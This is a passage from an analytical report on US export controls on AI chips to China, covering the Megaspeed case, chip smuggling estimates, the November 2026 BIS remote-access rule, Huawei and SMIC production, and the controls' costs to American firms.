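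American officials allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, but they have not published proof. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reports of charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of November 11. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore found no basis for prosecuting the former chief executive but is still investigating the company.

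Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that it complies with US export controls. It also says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If investigators can compare the count with Nvidia's sales records, they could tell whether chips are missing, but not who used the remaining chips.

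On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) reports that BIS cited a risk that the companies could divert advanced computing equipment. The law allows BIS to list companies for risk, so the listing is not a finding that they diverted any. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply the seven, which cuts off new chips and American spare parts but does not recover chips they already have.

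One of the seven is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", denied any diversion and said it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself (Liang, 2026, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*). Earlier that year, BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 AI chips to Alibaba itself in China. It is odd to trust a parent company with that many chips and presume that its subsidiary should have none, but the two decisions can be consistent because the approved sales came with conditions on who could use the chips.

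The listing came 17 months after the inspection. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, challenged Commerce's handling of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Part of the delay may have a legitimate explanation, since Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and a listing can alert suspects. But the Justice Department was still investigating when BIS listed the company, so the criminal case evidently did not rule out a listing. BIS was also holding back from listing Chinese firms during the trade truce with Beijing.

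### How much smuggling is there?

Smuggling is a separate problem from rental because the chips physically enter China. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (CNAS, 2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a register of advanced chips and inspect random samples of them. In 2025 they estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the previous year, with a central estimate of 140,000.

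The range is so wide that the central figure is not very reliable by itself. But if it is roughly right, the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 was more than two-thirds of the 200,000 that BIS thought Huawei could make in 2025.

The Department of Justice says it has charged 17 people in six investigations under the Trump administration over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. In March 2026 it announced charges against three people accused of conspiring to divert servers assembled in the United States (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The number of cases depends on how hard officials look as well as how much smuggling there is, so a rise in cases does not show that smuggling is growing.

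Nvidia long played down the diversion of its chips. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, he testified that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, and that lawmakers signalled they would keep investigating.

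Huang's two statements about smuggling may both have been honest, but the change between them weakens Nvidia's case for relying on its own checks. Nvidia had rated the risk of diversion as low in every H200 application that Congress published in November.

### Why the government acted only in 2026

The US government had known about the rental gap for years. Khan had described it in 2021, and BIS acknowledged it in October 2023. That year, researchers from CSET and CNAS suggested ways to limit Chinese access to AI chips through cloud providers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that cloud companies verify their customers and keep records of very large training runs.

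Officials therefore already knew about the gap, but one obstacle to closing it was the law. BIS had twice said that cloud computing was outside its regulations, so members of Congress proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled goods. The House passed versions in September 2024 and January 2026, but BIS still lacked that explicit power when it wrote its own rule.

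The Biden administration's diffusion rule would have limited the problem by capping chip sales to many foreign data centres, but the Trump administration dropped it and took 18 months to replace this part of it. During that time it was negotiating with Beijing and promoting sales of American AI technology abroad. Chinese customers also brought revenue to data centres that bought Nvidia's chips, so the industry had a reason to oppose restrictions.

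Megaspeed became a major news story in early November 2026. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Morrison Foerster notes that people were predicting intense scrutiny from Congress. The scandal probably explains the timing of the rule's publication but not the decision to draft it, since officials are unlikely to have written a complex 132-page rule in the few days after the story broke.

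The outside research seems to have had little effect on the rule's timing. It may have influenced the content, since the rule addresses a problem that CSET described five years earlier, but that overlap is the weakest grade of evidence. BIS named no study when it announced the rule.

### How the new control works

BIS restricted what buyers abroad may do with advanced AI chips, without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. If a company knows that a data centre will use such a chip to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese customers, it now needs a licence to export the chip or a server that contains it, to move either between foreign countries, or to transfer either within one. Chinese customers here means companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

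BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The TPP of an Nvidia H100 is 15,832, which gives:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese customers with at most 757 H100s without crossing the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, it reaches the threshold at about 333 chips.

This is a small amount of computing power for AI developers. Even at their full rated speed on 8-bit numbers, 757 H100s would need more than two years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount of training computation at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. The chips are enough to train smaller models or run finished ones for many users.

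BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers" to keep operators from avoiding the control by spreading chips across several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. For example, if an operator rents 300 H100s to Chinese customers at each of three sites, each site provides about 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold. If the sites are linked, the total is about 14.2 million and the operator's suppliers need a licence. A cloud company might keep each site below the threshold by putting its Chinese customers on unlinked sites, but the customers would then find it harder to train one large model across them.

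The control also covers changes in how chips are used after a sale. If a Thai company buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later wants to rent them to a Chinese customer, it needs a licence for the new use. This requirement applies even to a company that was not involved in the original sale. It also applies if the chips are built into a foreign-made server, because BIS allows no de minimis share for this control.

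Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". The threat concerns future exports because the US government cannot easily remove chips from a building in Malaysia, but it can stop the operator from getting the next generation of chips.

BIS exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers a large commercial use that has little to do with the most advanced AI models. But a chip used to recommend videos can also be used to train a language model, and an operator may find it hard to tell which its customer is doing.

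The control also seems not to cover a Chinese customer who rents chips that have never left the United States, because it applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Khan raised that case in 2021.

### Licences for five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whether or not the buyer has any Chinese customers. BIS says these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement excludes buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but Morrison Foerster notes that whoever ships or transfers the chips must report on these deals. Stan says the reports are monthly.

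The table shows what the two parts mean for an order of 2,000 H100s if the seller knows the buyer's plans and no other restriction applies.

| Plan for the chips | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys them for Malaysia | Licence | Licence |
| A Malaysian company buys them for local customers | No licence | Licence |
| An American company installs them in Malaysia for American customers | No licence | No licence, but regular reports |
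| A German company installs them in Germany for Chinese customers | No licence | Licence |
| A German company installs them in Germany and rents 500 to Chinese customers | No licence | No licence |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage over local and other foreign ones. A Japanese company that builds a data centre in Malaysia has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor there does not. The security argument is that Washington can investigate and punish an American company more easily than a foreign one. But the exclusion also serves the administration's commercial aim of having American companies provide AI to the rest of the world.

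BIS tightened its test for foundries at the same time. If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer of an advanced chip, the foundry now has fewer ways to show that the chip is not a controlled AI chip, and which ways remain depends on where the designer or its parent is based. Stan reports that the change affects designers in the countries that now face a licence requirement. Huawei got chips from TSMC through a front company, and the change makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through one in Singapore or Malaysia.

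### A BIS rule that BIS did not write

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS normally drafts the export regulations itself, and other departments review them. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The National Security Council has often pushed BIS to act, as it did in 2022, but Commerce still wrote that rule.

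The Treasury's part is especially surprising because in 2022 it had argued hardest for narrow chip controls. It may have become involved because Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had led trade talks with China in 2025, which gave the department a direct interest in how new restrictions would affect the truce. The White House may also have wanted someone other than BIS to handle the matter while BIS was under attack over Megaspeed.

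It is also unusual for an agency to tell the public that others wrote its rule. BIS may have wanted to show that the whole government supported the rule, or to distance itself from one it disliked. Either way, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the finding about the five risky countries, according to Johnson, and BIS must now process the applications and enforce the rule.

### Checking where chips are

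An export licence is of limited use if nobody can check whether the buyer kept the chip where it promised to. The Chip Security Act, which Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

One way to check a chip's location is to time signals to and from it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a code that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply after four milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most two milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster. The smuggler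 could try to steal the secret key that the chip uses to produce the code and reply from a different machine, so the method depends on how well the chip protects that key.

Nvidia opposes mandatory tracking and kill switches, which it says would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit. A location check does not require a kill switch, and in December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that lets data-centre operators verify where their chips are. The commercial risk to Nvidia is clearer, because China's internet regulator cited American proposals to track chips when it questioned the company about the H20 in July 2025.

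Location checks would help against smuggling but not against rental, because a chip in Johor would pass every check even while a company in Beijing was using it over the internet. To enforce the new control on data centres, officials need to know who the customers are, which is harder to verify than a chip's location.

### Can BIS enforce the rule?

Much depends on what the seller knows or has reason to know. BIS requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to check whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. But a chip seller may be several steps removed from the chip's user. For example, Nvidia sells to a server maker, which sells to a data-centre operator, which rents to a cloud company with thousands of customers. A Chinese company that hides behind a shell firm has a good chance of getting through at least one of these checks,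 while honest operators have to investigate every customer.

Morrison Foerster also objects that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about whether earlier data centres serving Chinese companies were legal. Operators could reasonably have relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions. If BIS now argues that some of those arrangements broke the rules, companies may be less willing to come forward about them.

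Smugglers can get around the list of five countries by moving to other countries, as they have done before when BIS restricted a region. The new list covers Brazil but not India, one of the places where the Carnegie Endowment expected them to go next. The control on data centres applies worldwide, so it should limit this problem for rented chips, but smugglers can still look for a country where buying chips needs no licence.

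BIS has a depleted staff, yet it must now review chip sales to five more countries and decide which data centres count as linked. Grunewald and Fist pointed out in 2025 that it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. More staff would remedy both the slow licensing that industry complains about and the weak enforcement that hawks complain about.

BIS therefore needs help from the countries where the data centres are. According to IANS, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said after the Megaspeed listing that "we do not enforce America's export controls". He added that Singapore did not want companies to use the country to get around those controls, and that it assists American checks and investigates breaches of its own laws. This cooperation is useful, but renting chips to a Chinese company need not break any Singaporean law. Washington has threatened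 countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and Entity List designations. These threats may persuade a government to let American inspectors in, but they could also make it less willing to share what it finds.

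## What the controls did to Chinese chipmaking and American firms

Supporters and critics of the controls were each partly right. Before 2022, supporters expected China to remain unable to make advanced chips in volume. Critics expected the controls to speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency and hurt the American firms that lost sales. By late 2026, SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips in quantity, but Huawei's AI chips totalled less than 4 percent of the computing power that Nvidia produced. Chinese AI models were only months behind American ones. American suppliers of blacklisted Chinese companies lost business, while Nvidia grew enormously, with China contributing little to that growth.

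These facts alone don't measure what the controls achieved, because nobody knows what China would have done without them. Beijing set its goal of a world-leading chip industry in 2014, five years before the Huawei listing, so some of the progress since then would have come anyway.

### Huawei's phone and SMIC's factories

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. The United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC three years earlier. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* cites Huawei's recovery as evidence that controls will not hold back Chinese innovation in the long run. It adds that Huawei's later Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and five from elsewhere.

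The phone is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rule than it first appears, because SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in July 2022. SMIC's later production capacity is more telling. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC could make 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

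The rule failed by its own standard, since BIS had tried to cut off factories like these. Khan had expected such controls to freeze or shrink China's advanced capacity, but his plan required all the toolmaking countries to take part. Instead, SMIC kept getting tools and maintenance from allied countries, and Chinese factories had stockpiled machines before the controls took effect. SMIC's expansion is therefore weak evidence of whether a complete cutoff would have worked.

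The controls did more to limit how advanced SMIC's chips could become. SMIC has no EUV machines. According to Epoch AI, its best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Epoch expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nanometres this decade.

AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that if ASML had delivered its first EUV machine to SMIC in 2019, SMIC would have bought many more and probably become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. This is speculative, but Beijing had the money and the motive. If the argument is right, the most effective control may have been the one the Dutch applied in 2019 under American pressure, before any of the big BIS rules.

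### How many AI chips Huawei makes

A factory that makes good phone processors can still struggle with AI chips, because they are much larger. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a single one can ruin a chip. In a simple model, the share of chips with no defect is:

e<sup>−(chip area × defects per unit of area)</sup>

Suppose a factory leaves one fatal defect in every 5 square centimetres. About 82 percent of its chips would work if each measured 100 square millimetres, roughly the size of a phone processor. The share falls to 45 percent at 400 square millimetres and to 26 percent at 665.

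Those last two figures are the approximate sizes of the dies, or processor pieces, in Huawei's Ascend 950 and older Ascend 910C. Each chip contains two dies. Epoch thinks Huawei switched to smaller ones because it expected to depend more on SMIC, whereas TSMC had reportedly made many of the dies for the 910C. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC.

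Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 chips. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, cites sources who expected 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch estimates 800,000.

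The estimates may partly measure different things. Huawei had stockpiled about 2.9 million dies that TSMC made before the United States stopped the shipments. A chip that Huawei assembles from these dies adds to China's computing power but is not evidence of what Chinese factories can make.

For 2026 Epoch estimates 1.5 million chips, which it breaks down by the memory they use.

| Chip | Units, 2026 | Memory |
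|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei can no longer buy legally. Half use slower memory, which makes them less useful for tasks that constantly fetch data from memory, such as writing a long answer.

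The 1.5 million chips together have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. If all 879,000 American AI chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 had been H200s, they would have matched the computing power of Huawei's output for the whole year.

McGuire, a supporter of the controls, predicted in December 2025 that Huawei would make one million AI chips in 2026, or two million on aggressive assumptions. He expected even two million to give Huawei only about 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. If Epoch is right, his main estimate for 2025 was too low by half, but his conclusion about 2026 has held up because Nvidia's output is growing so fast.

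These are comparisons on paper. Huawei partly makes up the difference by linking more chips into one system (384 in a model already on sale, against 72 in Nvidia's), though its less mature software probably widens the gap again. Market evidence also points to a shortage. In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next training chip by three quarters but admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei and three Chinese competitors have also raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent (Reuters, *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026).

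### Memory and tools

The shortage is now mainly of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). BIS restricted HBM in December 2024, but by then Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks. Epoch estimates that the stockpile was enough for one to two million Ascend chips and would run out in 2026. The stockpile delayed the control's effect, which was not visible in Huawei's 2025 output.

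CXMT is China's best hope of replacing the foreign memory. It planned to start limited production of HBM3E, the type in Nvidia's H200, by the end of 2026. Reuters' sources said that only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's chips were usable, compared with about 70 percent of SK Hynix's, and that CXMT's performed more like the previous generation. Companies would not normally start production with yields this low, but CXMT is doing so because Chinese chip designers badly need memory and pay several times the usual price for it through unofficial channels.

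CXMT has succeeded in ordinary memory, with 10 percent of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. CSIS reports that China's share rose from close to zero to 5 percent in about five years. Critics of the controls can fairly cite this as rapid progress under them. But BIS kept CXMT off the Entity List in 2024, and the company has faced looser restrictions than SMIC. Its growth may therefore reflect access to foreign tools as much as an ability to manage without them.

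Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028 but at least 13 times Huawei's output in 2026. Supporters of the controls usually compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's, which matters for a race between the two countries. The absolute number matters more for questions such as whether China's military has enough chips, and it is rising quickly.

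China has made less visible progress in replacing foreign chipmaking tools. Khan and Flynn put its share of the world market at about 2 percent in 2020. Its tool imports have since risen, reaching $50.4 billion in 2025, which suggests that Chinese toolmakers have not taken over their home market. They may still have gained share, since the whole market grew. Beijing's requirement that new factories buy at least half of their tools from Chinese suppliers will help those firms, though it suggests that many factories would otherwise choose foreign machines. Khan thought China would need at least ten years to sell an EUV machine. Epoch does not expect Chinese versions of the advanced lithography machines until after 2030, so Khan's prediction is on course but still untested.

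### DeepSeek, Moonshot and the gap in computing power

The controls have done much less to hold back Chinese AI models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that roughly matched leading American ones, and published its weights. DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until the autumn of 2023. R1 is good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn, but weaker evidence of what DeepSeek could have done if BIS had blocked the H800 from the start.

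Moonshot's Kimi models are among the strongest that anyone can download. The company has reportedly used American chips in Thailand, so its success does not show that Chinese chips are good enough either. DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch.

AI Frontiers concluded in July 2025 that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they might make it harder to serve those models to many users. DeepSeek had to restrict access to R1 after its release, presumably because it had too few chips to meet demand. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". But AI Frontiers also cites reports that up to 80 percent of China's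 AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres owned by state companies.

Chinese companies trail American ones by much more in computing power than in models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. The estimate excludes chips they rent abroad.

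Smuggling makes the figures less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total and equal to three quarters of what Huawei is expected to produce in 2026. If the median is right, better enforcement could have reduced China's computing power by more than most changes to the rules.

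Despite having so few chips, Chinese developers have stayed close to their American competitors. One reason is that training a leading model takes only part of the computing power that a large American company owns, and a Chinese developer can concentrate its chips on that task. It can also learn from published research. The officials who planned the 2022 controls expected the effect to grow as AI needed more computing power, and they may yet be right, since American companies are building much larger data centres. But Chinese developers have stayed close for longer than that argument would suggest.

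### What the listings cost American suppliers

The most careful study of the cost to American firms is *Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts. They collected every Chinese name that BIS had put on the Entity List, the military end-user list and a milder list of buyers it could not verify, then used a commercial database of business relationships to find the American companies that supplied the listed buyers.

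They first looked at share prices. They estimated how each supplier's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the days around a listing. The sample covers 250 such events between 2010 and 2022 and 156 suppliers. In the 20 trading days after the announcement, the shares fell an average of 2.5 percent more than expected, which cost each supplier an average of $857 million in market value. Multiplied by 156, that comes to about $130 billion.

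The second part of the study followed suppliers for three years before and after a customer's first listing. It compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The affected suppliers did worse:

- Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their workforce by 6.6 percent.
- Their operating profit fell by an amount equal to a quarter of its average.
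- Banks lent them less and charged them higher interest.
- Their capital spending did not fall significantly.

American suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared future listings or resale to listed firms. They didn't find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the lost ones, despite hopes that allied buyers would quickly fill the gap.

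The $130 billion figure adds up investors' reactions to many separate listings over more than a decade, so it is neither an annual cost nor a measure of lost sales. The study covers suppliers in many industries, not only chips. It examines restrictions on named buyers, so it does not directly measure the cost of the October 2022 rule, which restricted sales to all of China.

The study also gives critics some of their best evidence about self-sufficiency. After a listing, Chinese companies lost American suppliers but found enough new Chinese ones that their total number of suppliers did not change significantly. Foreign companies that already supplied them earned more revenue, especially those based in countries allied with the United States. (An earlier version, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, reported that these companies' profits rose too, but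 that result is not statistically significant in the revised version.) Crosignani and colleagues also cite other research finding that the controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relies less on American technology.

So the controls did push listed companies towards Chinese suppliers. The database does not show whether the new suppliers were as good, because it counts relationships and does not measure product quality. It would count a company's switch from an American chip to a worse Chinese one as a successful substitution.

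### Nvidia and the toolmakers

The Boston Consulting Group predicted in 2020 that broad controls would send the American chip industry into decline. That has not happened, though the AI boom makes the prediction hard to judge. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in China. That is only about 4 percent of even the $57 billion in total revenue it had in the same quarter a year earlier.

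Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has "now dropped to zero", Tom's Hardware reports. One estimate had put that share at 95 percent before the controls. Huawei expected about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026. Critics of the controls predicted this, but Washington did not cause all of it, because Beijing has also limited purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips. Critics could reply that Beijing would have been less determined to do without Nvidia if Washington had never cut off China's supply.

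Nvidia's loss has so far been modest because it can sell nearly every chip it makes to customers outside China. If demand from those customers weakened, losing Chinese sales would hurt Nvidia much more.

American toolmakers lost less than many people feared. The three largest still sold more than $20 billion of equipment to China in 2024. However, some of those sales came from Chinese factories buying early because they expected tighter rules. Those purchases hid part of the cost of the controls and may reduce sales in later years. CSIS adds that American and allied companies reportedly know less about China's chip industry because they do less business there.

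### The Cold War comparison

The nearest precedent is CoCom, the allies' Cold War committee on export controls, but CSIS argues that the comparison fails. Cold War controls usually covered large, slow-changing technologies such as aircraft engines, while chips are tiny and easy to hide. The Soviet Union bought little from the United States except grain, whereas American and Chinese supply chains are closely linked. China is also much better at developing new technology than it used to be.

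The point about size applies much less to chipmaking tools than to chips. CSIS accepts that controls on tools could work, because the machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain. But the Soviet Union acquired thousands of Western chipmaking machines despite CoCom, so even large equipment can get past controls.

China is closer to the frontier than the Soviet Union was in 1986. Epoch estimates that Huawei's AI chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, while the CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind. CoCom's export controls don't account for the whole Soviet lag, since central planning held back Soviet industry in many fields, and American controls don't account for all of China's lag either.

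CoCom had two advantages that the United States lacks today. Its members could block one another's sales, while the Netherlands now decides for itself what ASML may sell. The West also gave up little business by refusing to equip Soviet factories. A comparable embargo on China would cost the allies far more, because China bought most of the immersion lithography machines that ASML sold in 2024. Those machines may matter more in the long run than the smuggled AI chips, because each one can make new chips for years.
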